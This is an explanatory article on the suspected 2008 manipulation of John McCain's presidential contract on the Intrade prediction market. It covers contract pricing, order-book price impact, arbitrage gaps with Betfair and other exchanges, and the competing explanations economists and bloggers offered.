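# The alleged manipulation of John McCain's contract on Intrade in 2008 and the exchange's response

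## Intrade's election contracts and the events of autumn 2008

In September and October 2008, large orders on Intrade, a Dublin-based exchange where members bet real money on future events, repeatedly raised the price of a bet on John McCain winning the US presidency and lowered the price of a bet on Barack Obama. Bloggers, journalists and some economists suspected that someone was trying to make McCain's campaign look stronger than it was. Intrade traced the trades mainly to one firm, which it described as an "institutional" member but did not name, and found no breach of its rules. Nobody has proved that the orders were an attempt at manipulation.

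Economists call exchanges like Intrade prediction markets. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes them as markets in contracts whose payoff depends on an unknown future event. Outsiders are mostly interested in the price, which can serve as a forecast because traders with money at stake have a reason to bet against a price that looks wrong. By 2008, many people followed Intrade's prices alongside the opinion polls.

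### The contract and its price

An Intrade contract paid $10 if the named event happened and nothing otherwise. The exchange quoted prices on a scale of 0 to 100 points, with each point worth $0.10, so a McCain contract at 40 points cost $4. The buyer would make a $6 profit if McCain won and lose the $4 if he didn't.

The seller took the other side of the bet. *Intrade*, Ritter's Voice of America lesson on the exchange, uses the example of a contract on whether prosecutors would charge Lewis Libby, an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney. People who had sold at 80 points received $8 a contract and owed $10 when he was charged, so they lost $2 on each.

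A seller did not need to own a contract beforehand. Intrade matched a member willing to buy at 40 points with one willing to sell at 40. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of Intrade's trading records from the 2012 election, note that the exchange required each trader to deposit enough to cover their worst possible loss. For a contract at 40 points, the buyer deposited $4 and the seller $6, and one of them would eventually receive the combined $10. Either could exit early by trading the contract at the current market price.

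On 3 November 2008, the day before the election, Zumbrun (2008) reported in *Can Intrade Win After The Election?* that open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, was 576,895 for McCain and 548,227 for Obama. Between five and six million dollars was therefore at stake on each candidate.

The step from price to probability takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a trader believes that McCain's chance of winning is *q*, and the contract trades at *p* points. The expected profit from buying one contract, in dollars, is

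*q* × 0.10 × (100 − *p*) − (1 − *q*) × 0.10 × *p* = 0.10 × (100*q* − *p*)

which is positive when *q* is greater than *p*/100 and negative when it is smaller. At 40 points, then, anyone who gives McCain better than a 40 percent chance has a reason to buy, and anyone who gives him less has a reason to sell. The price comes to rest where the two groups' orders balance, and people read 40 points as a 40 percent chance.

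That reading assumes that traders care only about expected profit, which economists call risk neutrality. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this is reasonable for prediction markets because the sums are usually small, but they add that price and probability can differ when the event also affects traders' wealth. A person who stands to lose a great deal elsewhere if McCain wins may pay 45 for a contract he thinks is worth 40, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Rothschild and Sethi also point out that prices give more weight to the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who need not be the best informed.

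### Bids, asks and liquidity

Members' offers to buy a contract are called bids, and their offers to sell are called asks. The order book lists all standing bids and asks, with the number of contracts at each price. If a new order matches a standing offer, it trades immediately, starting with the best price available. Otherwise, it joins the book.

Abramson (2010), in *Using Intrade.com to Teach Campaign Strategies in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, recorded some of Intrade's bids from early on 24 September 2008 for a contest among his students at Michigan State University. Intrade listed contracts on the winning party as well as on the individual candidates. For the party contracts, the best bid was $5.42 for the Democrats, $4.46 for the Republicans and $0.02 for neither, or 54.2, 44.6 and 0.2 points. Abramson uses the bid to measure probability. Others use the last trade or the midpoint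 between bid and ask, but the choice makes much difference only in a quiet market.

An order's price impact is the change in price it causes by using up offers in the book, and it depends on how many units are on sale at each price. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2012) gives a snapshot of Intrade's book for Obama on an August afternoon in 2012, counted in units that pay $1 (a tenth of an Intrade contract). The cheapest 120 units were on sale at 56.9 points, the next 4,944 at 57.0, and another 210 at 57.1. Buying the first 5,064 units would have cost about $2,900 and raised the lowest ask to 57.1, a price impact of two tenths of a point.

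Now suppose the order book has only 100 contracts on sale at each whole point from 45 upwards. A buyer who wants 500 contracts at once takes everything from 45 to 49. This order costs $2,350, less than the one in the 2012 example, and raises the lowest ask by five points, to 50, even though nothing about the election has changed.

Liquidity is how much a person can trade without moving the price far. Traders call a market with little liquidity thin. The same contract can be liquid in the afternoon and thin late at night, when fewer members are trading. The visible order book somewhat understates liquidity, because some traders hold back their offers until they see a price they like. Rothschild and Pennock tested this by trading almost $3,000 of contracts and found that new offers appeared as the old ones ran out.

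### Hedge, arbitrage and manipulation

Most people who buy a McCain contract think McCain's chances are better than the price implies, but three other reasons for trading also matter in this case.

The first is to hedge, which means placing a bet to offset a loss that the same event would cause elsewhere. For example, a bookmaker whose customers had bet heavily on McCain might stand to lose $100,000 if he won. Even if it had no opinion about the election, the bookmaker could buy 10,000 McCain contracts on Intrade, which would pay it $100,000 if he won.

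Arbitrage means buying a contract where it is cheap and selling an equivalent one where it is expensive, to guarantee a profit. In an example from Rothschild and Pennock, a trader on 3 October 2012 could buy a bet on Mitt Romney at 19.6 on one exchange and sell the same bet at 29.8 on Intrade. The payout from the first bet would cover the debt on the second if Romney won, and neither bet would pay if he lost, so the trader would keep the difference of 10.2 points, less fees. Arbitrage can also work inside a single exchange. Abramson's three bids from September 2008 add up to 99.0 points, so a trader who sold all three contracts would have collected $9.90 and owed $10 whoever won. If the bids had added up to 103, the same sales would have guaranteed a profit of 30 cents before fees. Traders who look for such gaps tend to close them, since their buying raises the low price and their selling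 lowers the high one.

*Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* (Newman, 2010), a law review article that treats the McCain trades as one of its cases, uses a definition of manipulation from the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf. They define a "speculative attack" as "any trade uninformed by fundamentals, intended to change prices". Fundamentals are any information that bears on what the contract is really worth, such as a new poll or a candidate's illness. Manipulation, in their strict sense, is a speculative attack that succeeds in changing prices, which they say usually requires the trades to influence what other participants believe.

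In the debate over the McCain contract, "manipulation" had a looser meaning. Rothschild and Wolfers (2008), in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, used the term while leaving open how far the manipulation had succeeded, so for them the attempt was enough. In this sense, manipulation is trading intended to change the price and not based on information about the event.

Intention is the hard part of this definition to establish. A hedger also trades without any information about the event, and one in a hurry can move the price a long way in a thin market. This movement raises the hedger's costs, because each further contract is more expensive than the last, whereas the manipulator trades in order to cause it. An exchange's public record shows the time, price and quantity of each trade, so a hedger and a manipulator could leave much the same record.

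### Three places to bet on the election

Intrade was a privately owned Irish company that earned a five-cent commission on each trade. In July 2008 its chief executive, John Delaney, told the US futures regulator that the exchange had more than 82,000 members, most of them US residents, and asked for clarity on whether American law allowed it to operate there. Abramson warned his students that betting online from the United States was probably illegal.

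Betfair, a much larger betting exchange based in London, dealt mainly in sport. Its users also bet against one another, but in pounds and at decimal odds, which give the amount returned for each pound staked. The implied probability is 1 divided by the odds, so odds of 2.00 correspond to 50 percent.

The Iowa Electronic Markets are a research and teaching project that the University of Iowa has run since 1988. Since 1992 they have offered two kinds of presidential contract, one tied to each side's share of the vote and one that pays out on the winner of the popular vote (Erikson and Wlezien 2008). Iowa capped each trader at $500. Its winner contract differed slightly from Intrade's, because a candidate can win the popular vote and lose the presidency, as Al Gore did in 2000.

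American journalists quoted Intrade far more than its rivals, as Nate Silver, the founder of the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, observed during the next presidential campaign in a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *Rogue Trader* (2012). In 2008 Rothschild and Wolfers had already described Intrade as "home of the most-closely watched markets". Convenience probably explains much of this. Intrade's prices looked like percentages and needed no conversion. It offered contracts on who would be president, which was what readers wanted to know, and separate contracts on every state and on control of Congress, whereas Iowa had only two contracts on the general election. Betfair was hard to use from the United States.

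Intrade also had a reputation for accuracy from the 2004 election. A February 2007 article in The New York Times credited it with forecasting all 50 states correctly. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Prediction Traders Put Their Money on Obama* (2008), the company itself claimed 49 and admitted to missing Alaska. The Journal was a partner of Intrade, which supplied a play-money election market for the newspaper's readers.

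### McCain's price and the dated sequence of events

In mid-February 2008, with McCain close to securing the Republican nomination, his contract for the presidency traded at 32.8 points. It peaked in September. Shortly after the Republican convention ended on 4 September, the price was about 54, according to NBC Connecticut, and McCain was briefly a slight favourite.

Then the financial crisis broke. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the House of Representatives voted down the first bailout bill on 29 September. McCain's contract was at 36 by 2 October. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Futures traders bet on Obama, but they backed Kerry last time* dates the start of Obama's clear lead to early October. McCain's price was 14 later that month and 10 on 3 November. He lost the election the next day, and the contract expired at zero. Someone who had bought at 54 and held until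 then lost $5.40 a contract.

The disputed orders were placed during this long decline, most of which was unrelated to them.

- **8 September:** a writer on the political blog Daily Kos alleged that someone was "painting the tape" on Intrade, a stock-market expression for trades made to create a misleading price.
- **24 September:** Silver published a post on FiveThirtyEight under the title "Intrade Betting is Suspicious".
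- **2 October:** Rothschild and Wolfers, then both at the University of Pennsylvania, brought the suspicion of manipulation to readers of the Wall Street Journal.
- **16 October:** in a statement signed by Delaney, Intrade (2008) gave the result of its investigation.
- **17 October:** Rogin (2008), in *Trader Drove Up Price of McCain ‘Stock’ in Online Market*, reported that result for Congressional Quarterly, a news service covering Congress.
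- **19 October:** the New York Times reported on the unexplained differences between Intrade's prices and those of other betting sites.

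## How the orders moved McCain's price and how long the effect lasted

The Wall Street Journal article by Rothschild and Wolfers gives the fullest public account of the individual bursts of buying. At about 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, a burst of orders pushed McCain's price from 47 points to 51. About twelve hours later, another pushed it from 48 to 51. The price jumped from 43 to 46 at 11 p.m. on Wednesday, and from 42 to 47 at 11 p.m. on Thursday. The Tuesday was almost certainly 23 September, because the article, published on Thursday 2 October, then discusses the first presidential debate, which was held on Friday 26 September. The article itself gives only weekdays.

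Two more bursts came during the debate, the first at around 9:30 p.m., while McCain was doing badly, and the second at about 10:15. Someone who checked Intrade as the debate ended would have thought McCain had won, although instant polls by CBS and CNN pointed to Obama.

Moves of three to five points were large for this contract. Neither candidate's choice of running mate had moved the price as much, and the weekday bursts came when little was happening in the campaign. Intrade reported even larger moves, of up to 10 points upwards for McCain and up to 9 downwards for Obama. Rothschild and Wolfers give no prices for the debate, so the biggest jumps may have come then, or on days they don't cover. According to Intrade, the orders were large, came several at a time and were matched quickly. Some bought McCain and others sold Obama, which is nearly the same bet, since one man's defeat almost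 certainly meant the other's victory.

The weekday prices also give a rough idea of how long the effect lasted. McCain's price gained four points on Tuesday morning and had lost three of them by the evening. The evening burst ended at 51, but by the following night the price was 43, well below where that burst had started. Wednesday's price of 46 fell to 42 a day later. But McCain's price was falling anyway, and these figures don't show how much of each drop was a correction and how much was a response to news.

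Rothschild and Wolfers thought the price tended to drift back after each burst, "although some residual effect may remain". They also suggested that part of Obama's rise by 2 October was a recovery from weeks in which his price had been artificially low. An anonymous trader who commented under Intrade's statement, and claimed to have watched one burst live, said the disturbance lasted less than five minutes. Intrade said in the statement that its prices continued to differ from those elsewhere "for some time thereafter". These accounts are compatible, because most of a spike can disappear within minutes and still leave the price a point or two too high.

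### What a burst of buying costs

The order book from those nights is not public, so the following example is invented. Suppose McCain's contract last traded at 43 points and members have these contracts on sale:

| Ask (points) | Contracts on sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1,000 | $4,300 |
| 44 | 1,500 | $6,600 |
| 45 | 2,000 | $9,000 |
| 46 | 2,500 | $11,500 |
| Total | 7,000 | $31,400 |

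A trader who buys all 7,000 contracts pays $31,400 and raises the last price to 46. At a constant price of 43, the contracts would have cost $30,100, so the price increase added only $1,300.

The best bid may still be 42, and if other members now offer contracts at 43, the next trade will probably take place there.

The buyer has put in $31,400 but hasn't yet lost it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) make this point about their cost estimates in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, a study of a present-day prediction market. A trader who moves a price ends up holding a position and can later sell it. If the price falls back to 43 and the buyer sells everything there, the loss is $1,300, plus $700 in commission at five cents a contract each way. Selling all 7,000 contracts at that price would take some time, because a large sale pushes the price down.

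Holding the contracts until the election is much riskier. The buyer loses the whole $31,400 if McCain loses, and the contracts pay $70,000 if he wins. If his chance of winning is really 43 percent, the average payout is $30,100, and the expected loss is again $1,300.

The best-known figure in the case is the amount the investor put into the market. Rogin reported, citing the company, that this was "hundreds of thousands of dollars" over several weeks and that the investor suffered repeated losses. The blog post *Intrade Market Manipulation?* (2008) quoted another version of the story, which mentioned "great financial losses". The post's own guess was tens or maybe hundreds of thousands of dollars in opportunity costs, compared with buying similar contracts.

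Suppose, for illustration, that the firm spent $300,000 at an average of 45 points. If it sold after each burst, and the price had fallen back as in the example, it would have lost about 4 percent, or $12,000, to price impact. If it still held everything on 2 October, when McCain was at 36, it would have had a paper loss of $60,000. If it held until the election, it would have lost the full $300,000, though a hedge elsewhere might have paid out. Which of these happened is not publicly known.

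At 45 points, $200,000 to $900,000 would have bought between 44,000 and 200,000 contracts, or 8 to 35 percent of the McCain open interest on 3 November. The comparison is rough because the firm may have sold contracts before then and may have spent some of its money on selling Obama. Still, it suggests that the firm was a significant participant, even though Zumbrun reported that more than a million contracts had traded on each candidate. Moving the price late at night took far less money. Zumbrun thought "mere thousands of dollars" would be enough, and even at the $31,400 per burst in the invented example, $300,000 would pay for nine bursts.

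Giberson observed in a 2007 blog post, *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, that a trader can reach a chosen price by buying through the queue of standing orders, but can hold it there only with "pockets deep enough to satisfy all comers". In the example, the buyer would have to keep a bid at 46 and buy every contract that other members wanted to sell at that price. If they sold 20,000, he would need another $92,000, and if the contracts were really worth 43, he would expect to lose $6,000 of it.

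### Other sudden jumps in election prices

Four years earlier, something similar had happened to George W. Bush's contract on TradeSports, a Dublin exchange then connected to Intrade. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) reports that Bush's price fell from 54 points to 10 in three minutes on the afternoon of 15 October 2004. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades caused the drop. The investor had put in about $20,000, and the price returned to its old level within the hour.

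Rhode and Strumpf used the exchange's record of every trade to calculate that the October seller would have lost more than 10 percent by buying the contracts back at once. An earlier fall of 13 points, on 13 September, took longer to wear off. The price was still measurably low about 45 minutes after the selling stopped, and a quick buyback could have earned up to 4 percent. Rhode and Strumpf did not know the motive in either case, but they pointed out that if the October seller wanted press coverage, he got plenty of it for a tenth of the price of a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal.

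Mitt Romney's contract had an even shorter spike one Tuesday morning in October 2012. International Business Times' *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing* reports that his price went from 41 to over 49 within seconds and took six minutes to come down. Wolfers estimated that the buyer had put in $17,800 and lost $1,250. He thought the buyer might have been trying to manipulate the price or might have hit the wrong key.

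Hillary Clinton's contract behaved differently in 2007. It had been trading between 23 and 26 points when it rose to 40 around 12 May, and it stayed there for about a week. According to Newman, the economist Eric Zitzewitz noticed that the price was inconsistent with Intrade's other contracts. A member could have sold the contracts on Clinton, Obama, Al Gore and John Edwards for a combined 69 points and bought "Democrat to win" for 56, which guaranteed a profit of 13 points before fees. Two weeks after the jump, people were still bidding 33 or more for Clinton. When Giberson wrote in July, her price had only just returned to the mid-20s.

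Zitzewitz put the cost at about $10,000 over two weeks, less than the buyer of Romney contracts spent to move that price for six minutes. Again, nobody proved manipulation. But the case seems to conflict with Wolfers's conclusion from the Romney spike that "having a lasting effect is hard, and expensive". The election was still eighteen months away, and perhaps few members wanted to tie up money for that long to collect the 13 points. Sustaining an effect closer to an election could be very expensive. PBS reported that one trader who accounted for a third of all bets on Romney during the period that Rothschild and Sethi studied lost almost $4 million.

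The sums needed to move a price briefly have stayed modest. Ibrahim and Zaki studied Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025. In the contracts where they could measure an effect, a five-point price move typically accompanied $21,773 of net buying or selling, or $56,927 in the most prominent fifth of markets.

### Whether prices correct themselves

There is a theoretical argument that manipulators make prediction markets more accurate. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) start from a standard model of trading in which other traders see an order but can't tell whether whoever placed it knows something they don't. They add a manipulator who wants to profit but also wants the price to be near some target, and who minds more the further the price is from it.

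Other traders allow for the manipulation they expect. Suppose they expect a manipulator to push McCain's price up by three points on average. They then ignore three points of any rise, and the average push has no effect. But they can't allow for variation around that average. If the push is sometimes zero and sometimes six, the price will be three points too low or too high, and anyone with good information about the election can profit by betting against it. This chance to profit attracts informed traders and gives them a reason to learn more. Their extra trading can improve the price's accuracy by more than the manipulator reduces it.

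In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that a purchase still raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. The improvement is an average over all the occasions when someone might manipulate the price, and it depends on others knowing that this might happen. It also requires people with the money and the incentive to become informed. Few such people were on Intrade at 11 p.m. Delaney told Zumbrun that the exchange's unclear legal position in the United States affected members' confidence and therefore liquidity in certain markets.

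In the comments under Intrade's statement, one member claimed to have made about $15,000 trading against "the big guy", and another was pleased to have bought Obama contracts cheaply. But others said the spikes had put them off trading, which would leave the market thinner.

Rhode and Strumpf had tested directly whether prices correct themselves, on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000. One of them made eleven sets of trades worth $3,116 in total, about 2 percent of the market's volume. A digit of the Dow Jones stock index determined which party he backed, so the trades contained no information about the election. He placed them in the evening, some as late as 11:15 p.m., so that few people would be watching. On average, half the effect on prices was gone after two hours and all of it within twelve, although the effect of trades late in the campaign lasted about a day.

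In some rounds he traded only Iowa's vote-share contracts or only its winner contracts. The price of the other type barely moved, which suggests that traders did not treat his orders as news. This is better evidence than the Bush or Romney cases, because the experimenters knew why the trades took place. But Iowa's $500 limit meant that traders did not have to worry about a rich buyer returning to buy more, as one repeatedly did on Intrade in 2008.

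*Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort prices could destroy the information in laboratory market prices and mislead people who relied on them for forecasts. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, though, and the standing bids and asks remained informative. The invented order book, with its last price of 46 and best bid of 42, would lead us to expect this. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found in computer simulations that a large biased trader distorted prices for longer when other traders followed the crowd or learned slowly.

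*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), a working paper by Rasooly and Rozzi, describes the largest field experiment, which found effects that lasted for months. Rasooly and Rozzi bet on 817 questions on Manifold, a website whose play currency could be converted into donations to charity. They picked questions at random and raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points, or left it alone. The ten-point gap between the first two groups narrowed to about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days.

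Prices recovered faster on busy questions and on those with many traders. They also seemed to recover faster on questions that were listed on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. On those questions, 47 percent of the shock disappeared within a week, compared with 23 percent on the others, though the difference was only weakly significant. People who can look up a second estimate have less reason to believe a sudden price change, and anyone trading McCain's contract could consult opinion polls and two other exchanges. The Manifold markets were also tiny, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

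Manifold's pricing also makes a shock last longer. Its members trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price by formula. In the simplest case, the program keeps the product of the two reserves constant, and the price of "yes" is the "no" reserve divided by the sum of both. With 1,000 shares of each, the price is 50. Spending about 105 units of currency on "yes" raises it to 55, where it stays until somebody trades. Other members have to spend about 95 units on "no" to bring it back to 50.

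On Intrade's order book, traders could offer McCain contracts at the old price and wait for a buyer, which cost them nothing unless someone accepted the offer. The 60-day figure from Manifold therefore probably overstates how long a single burst of orders could have affected McCain's contract. But an order book did not guarantee a quick recovery, since Clinton's contract also traded on Intrade's order book and took weeks to come down.

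## Why Intrade's price differed from other exchanges

Most of each burst wore off within hours, but Obama's price on Intrade stayed below his price elsewhere for several weeks. Midas Oracle's *Are recent historical charts now useless for short-term prediction market analysis*, a page from a blog about prediction markets, includes a September post from a day when Intrade had McCain ahead. Betfair, the Iowa Electronic Markets and NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, all still favoured a Democrat. Later comparisons show the same pattern:

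| Date (2008) | Obama on Intrade | Obama elsewhere | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 52.3 | 61.7 (Betfair) | 9.4 |
| Shortly before 26 September | 51.4 | 60 (iPredict) | 8.6 |
| 26 September | 57 | 59 (iPredict) | 2 |
| 2 October | 64 | 74 (Betfair) | 10 |
| 6 October | about 65 | 74 to 80 (other oddsmakers) | 9 to 15 |

The figures for 24 September are Silver's, as Newman reports them. Betfair's odds on Obama were 1.62, equivalent to a 61.7 percent chance of winning. The next two rows come from a trader's post on the blog of iPredict, a New Zealand exchange. The prices for 2 October come from Rothschild and Wolfers, and those for 6 October come from *State market prescience* (2008), by a blogger who followed Intrade's state contracts.

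Rothschild and Wolfers also quoted a 70 percent chance for Obama from the Iowa markets, but that was his chance of winning the popular vote. The New York Times reported on 19 October that McCain's price had been up to ten points higher on Intrade than elsewhere, but Rothschild and Pennock note that the gap had already collapsed by mid-October.

### The arbitrage on 24 September

At Silver's prices, a trader could have bought Obama on Intrade at 52.3 and bet against him on Betfair at 61.7. For each $10 contract, the trader would have put up $5.23 on Intrade and $3.83 on Betfair, to cover the loss there if Obama won, for a total of $9.06, or 90.6 points.

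If Obama won, Intrade would pay $10 and the trader would lose the Betfair deposit. If he lost, the Intrade contract would expire worthless, but Betfair would return the deposit plus $6.17 in winnings, for a total of $10. Either way, the trader would gain 94 cents, or 9.4 points.

Fees reduced the profit from betting on both exchanges. Betfair took up to 5 percent of winnings, or 31 cents if Obama lost, which cut the profit in that case to 63 cents. Besides its 5-cent commission, Intrade charged the winner 10 cents when the contract expired, according to Overcoming Bias' *InTrade fee structure discourages selling the tails?* After fees, the profit was 79 cents if Obama won and 58 cents if he lost, a return of between 6 and 9 percent in six weeks.

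The trader who wrote on iPredict's blog made a similar trade, buying Obama at 51.4 on Intrade when his price on iPredict was 60. Other people were also pointing out the gap, and by 26 September it had shrunk to 2 points, which the trader thought too small to be worth the trouble. Most of the correction took place on Intrade, where Obama's price had risen by 5.6 points, while on iPredict it had fallen by only one.

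The trader may also have checked prices when there was no heavy buying. McCain's price was 42 just before the burst of buying at 11 p.m. on Thursday 25 September, about where it should have been with Obama at 57. In any case, Intrade and Betfair were ten points apart a week later.

### Obstacles to arbitrage

Withdrawal fees could wipe out a small trader's profit. In *The Problem With InTrade*, Salmon describes paying $53.10 to withdraw money by wire, $20 of it to Intrade and the rest to two banks. Someone who put $500 into the 24 September trade would have made about $44 if Obama won, but would then have had to withdraw all the money from Intrade.

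Moving money also took time. An arbitrageur who exploited a similar gap in 2012 listed the delays in Overcoming Bias' *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* Intrade took a day or two to approve a new account, and a bank transfer took at least two more days. Americans had to use bank transfers, while customers elsewhere could deposit by card immediately, but only up to $2,000 in the first month. These details are from 2012, but Intrade had already said in its October 2008 statement that arbitrage opportunities would be much shorter-lived once money could move between platforms more easily. Traders without money already on Intrade could not profit from a burst that faded overnight.

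The two halves of the trade were also in different currencies. If McCain won, the trader's whole return would be in pounds at Betfair. If the pound had also fallen by 10 percent before the election, the $9.69 due after commission would be worth only $8.72, and the trader would lose 39 cents instead of gaining 58. A bank could insure against this cheaply with currency futures, but most of Intrade's customers could not.

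There was also a risk that one of the exchanges would fail. Both were supposed to keep customers' money separate from their own, so Rothschild and Pennock considered the risk small but not negligible. In March 2013 Intrade found irregularities in its accounts and froze all its customers' money. It repaid everyone in full that November.

Few people could easily use both Intrade and Betfair. Betfair barred customers in the United States, where most of Intrade's members lived. The writer on iPredict's blog thought the legal restrictions on Americans benefited everyone else by leaving them more of the profit.

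The 2012 arbitrageur estimated that fees would consume the profit from any gap below about 3 points. Offsetting Behaviour's *intrade roundup* (2012), by another trader who used both exchanges, attributes small gaps to Betfair's charge on winnings and large ones to the difficulty of getting money into Intrade. This explains how a gap of nine or ten points could last, but not what opened it or why McCain's price was higher on Intrade.

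### Fortnow's objection

Silver suspected a "rogue trader". Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who helped run an electoral map based on market prices, disagreed the next day in *Markets and Polls* (Computational Complexity, 2008). He put Obama's chances at about 58 percent in the markets and 72 percent in Silver's poll-based model, and doubted that one trader could explain the 14-point difference. He wrote that the contracts traded in quite large volumes and that Obama's price bounced back after each fall.

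Fortnow thought that Silver's model was overconfident. A model that combines state polls needs an assumption about how closely the states' results move together. If a gaffe or a bad debate would reduce Obama's vote in both Ohio and New Mexico, he could lose all the close states at once, and his lead is less safe than it looks. Fortnow believed that the states were more closely linked than Silver assumed, and that market prices reflected this.

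Commenters replied that Fortnow had answered the wrong question. Silver had compared Intrade with his own model and with other exchanges, where Obama's price was about 61. Traders on Betfair were betting on the same states, so a link between the results in Ohio and New Mexico should have lowered Obama's price there too. Fortnow's argument could explain why markets in general gave Obama a lower chance than Silver did, but not why his price was lower on Intrade than on Betfair.

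Another commenter thought that Silver had used the wrong Intrade contracts. The contracts on the winning party were consistently more favourable to the Democrats than those on individual candidates, and more in line with the state contracts. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Early on 24 September, Abramson recorded a bid of 54.2 for the Democrats, which was 1.9 points above Silver's price for Obama but still 7.5 points below Betfair's.

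### Intrade's party and state contracts

The party contracts are more useful as a check on McCain's own price. McCain could hardly become president unless the Republicans won, but they could conceivably have won with someone else, so his contract should never have cost more than theirs. Midas Oracle reported that at one point it did. Currency risk and slow transfers between exchanges can't explain this discrepancy, because a member could have sold McCain's contract and bought the Republicans' in dollars within a single account. Heavy buying of McCain's contract would produce it, but so would a lack of interest in the party contracts, which were more thinly traded.

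Rothschild and Wolfers found that Intrade's contracts on the swing states did not follow McCain's price during the bursts. Neither did prices at Betfair, the British bookmakers or the play-money markets. Real news about McCain's chances should have moved at least some of them.

Intrade and Betfair also agreed about the states. On 2 October both gave Obama a 68 percent chance of winning Colorado, which Rothschild and Wolfers considered the state most likely to decide the election. This suggests that the two groups of traders had a similar view of the campaign and differed mainly over the national contract. It doesn't show that Betfair's national price was right, because if Colorado was going to decide the election, Obama's chance of becoming president should have been near 68 percent, between Intrade's 64 and Betfair's 74.

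*State market prescience* used 5,000 simulations to combine Intrade's prices for all the states. In each simulation, the prices moved until election day about as much as they had in recent months, with about the same links between states, and each state went to the party with the higher final price. On 21 September, when Obama's own contract was close to 50, he reached at least 269 electoral votes in 76.8 percent of the simulations. A 269-269 tie was assumed to go to Obama.

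Obama led in states worth 273 electoral votes that day. McCain was ahead by less than five points in Nevada, Ohio and Virginia, so Obama had more chances to gain states than to lose them. But the simulations assumed that the following weeks would resemble the previous months, and they gave Obama a much higher chance of winning than any exchange did. By 6 October they put his chance at close to 97 percent, while other oddsmakers put it at 74 to 80 percent. So unusual trading on Intrade can't explain most of the difference between the simulations and Obama's price there.

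The state contracts were also very thinly traded. One of Fortnow's commenters listed the number of contracts traded in several swing states, including five in Colorado and one in Michigan. In Florida, Obama's last traded price rose from 50 to 58 in seven minutes, but the final trade was for a single contract, and the best bid was 51 and the best ask 54. Fortnow had recently changed how his map worked because odd trades had turned California Republican for a couple of hours. State prices did not react to a burst of trading at 11 p.m., perhaps partly because nobody was trading those contracts, so Betfair's failure to react is stronger evidence.

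### Rival explanations for the lasting gap

Rothschild and Wolfers thought the bursts of buying might have had a lasting effect on Intrade's price, which would explain why it favoured McCain more than other exchanges' prices did. But the bursts with published prices each added only three to five points, while the gap on 2 October was ten points. For the bursts to explain the whole gap, some must have been larger, or the buyer must have kept buying more quietly between them. The public record of trades might settle this, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of it.

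The timing gives this explanation some support. Rothschild and Wolfers wrote on 2 October that the unusual orders were continuing, and two weeks later the gap had shrunk sharply. However, gaps also tend to narrow as a race becomes one-sided. Obama was at about 85 on Intrade on 22 October, so a ten-point gap would have required a price of about 95 elsewhere.

The September post on Midas Oracle suggested that the gap came from Intrade's customers. It said Intrade had probably leaned Republican since at least 2004 because it advertised to the more Republican parts of the American public, but acknowledged that this might be completely wrong. A permanent lean doesn't easily explain a gap that disappeared before the election, and Republican enthusiasts would presumably have overpriced McCain in Colorado as well.

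An exchange can also draw most of its traders from one political side without its price favoring that side. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined individual trades on Kalshi, an American exchange, in the month before the 2024 election. Most of the money came from Democratic areas, where 28 percent of voters chose the Republicans, but 60 percent of the money backed Republican candidates. Among traders with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93 percent of the volume, the side a trader took was unrelated to the politics of the trader's home area.

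Party mattered more on PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract. In 2016, registered Republicans there placed 58 percent of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36 percent for registered Democrats. Crane and Strumpf argue that such limits stop profit-seeking traders from betting enough to set the price. Intrade had no comparable limit, but its slow and expensive deposits may have had some of the same effect.

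The last explanation is that bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes. Clinton's contract held at 5 points for months after Obama had secured the nomination, according to *Selling delusion short*. Intrade's fees discouraged people from correcting such prices. Someone who sold at 5 points had to tie up $9.50 to earn 50 cents, and would almost always pay the 10-cent winner's fee out of that 50 cents.

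Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, used a formula that other economists had estimated from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004 to correct Intrade's 2008 prices for this bias:

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the price is a fraction of 1. The formula leaves a price of 50 unchanged and moves every other price away from 50. It raises Obama's 52.3 on 24 September to only 53.8, so it accounts for little of that day's gap.

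Correcting both exchanges' 2 October prices for the tendency to overpay for long shots widens the gap between them from 10 points to 13, because Intrade's 64 becomes 72 and Betfair's 74 becomes 85. Correcting only Intrade's price would nearly close the gap, but Betfair's customers presumably overpaid for long shots too. The bias could explain the gap only if it was much stronger on Intrade.

### The larger gap in 2012

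In 2012, Intrade again gave the Republican candidate a better chance than Betfair did. In the version of their study published in *Algorithmic Finance* in 2014, Rothschild and Pennock found that traders could buy Obama's contract on Intrade for less than its selling price on Betfair on all but two days of the year up to the election. The gap exceeded five points on 64 of the last 85 days and peaked at more than 23 points on election night.

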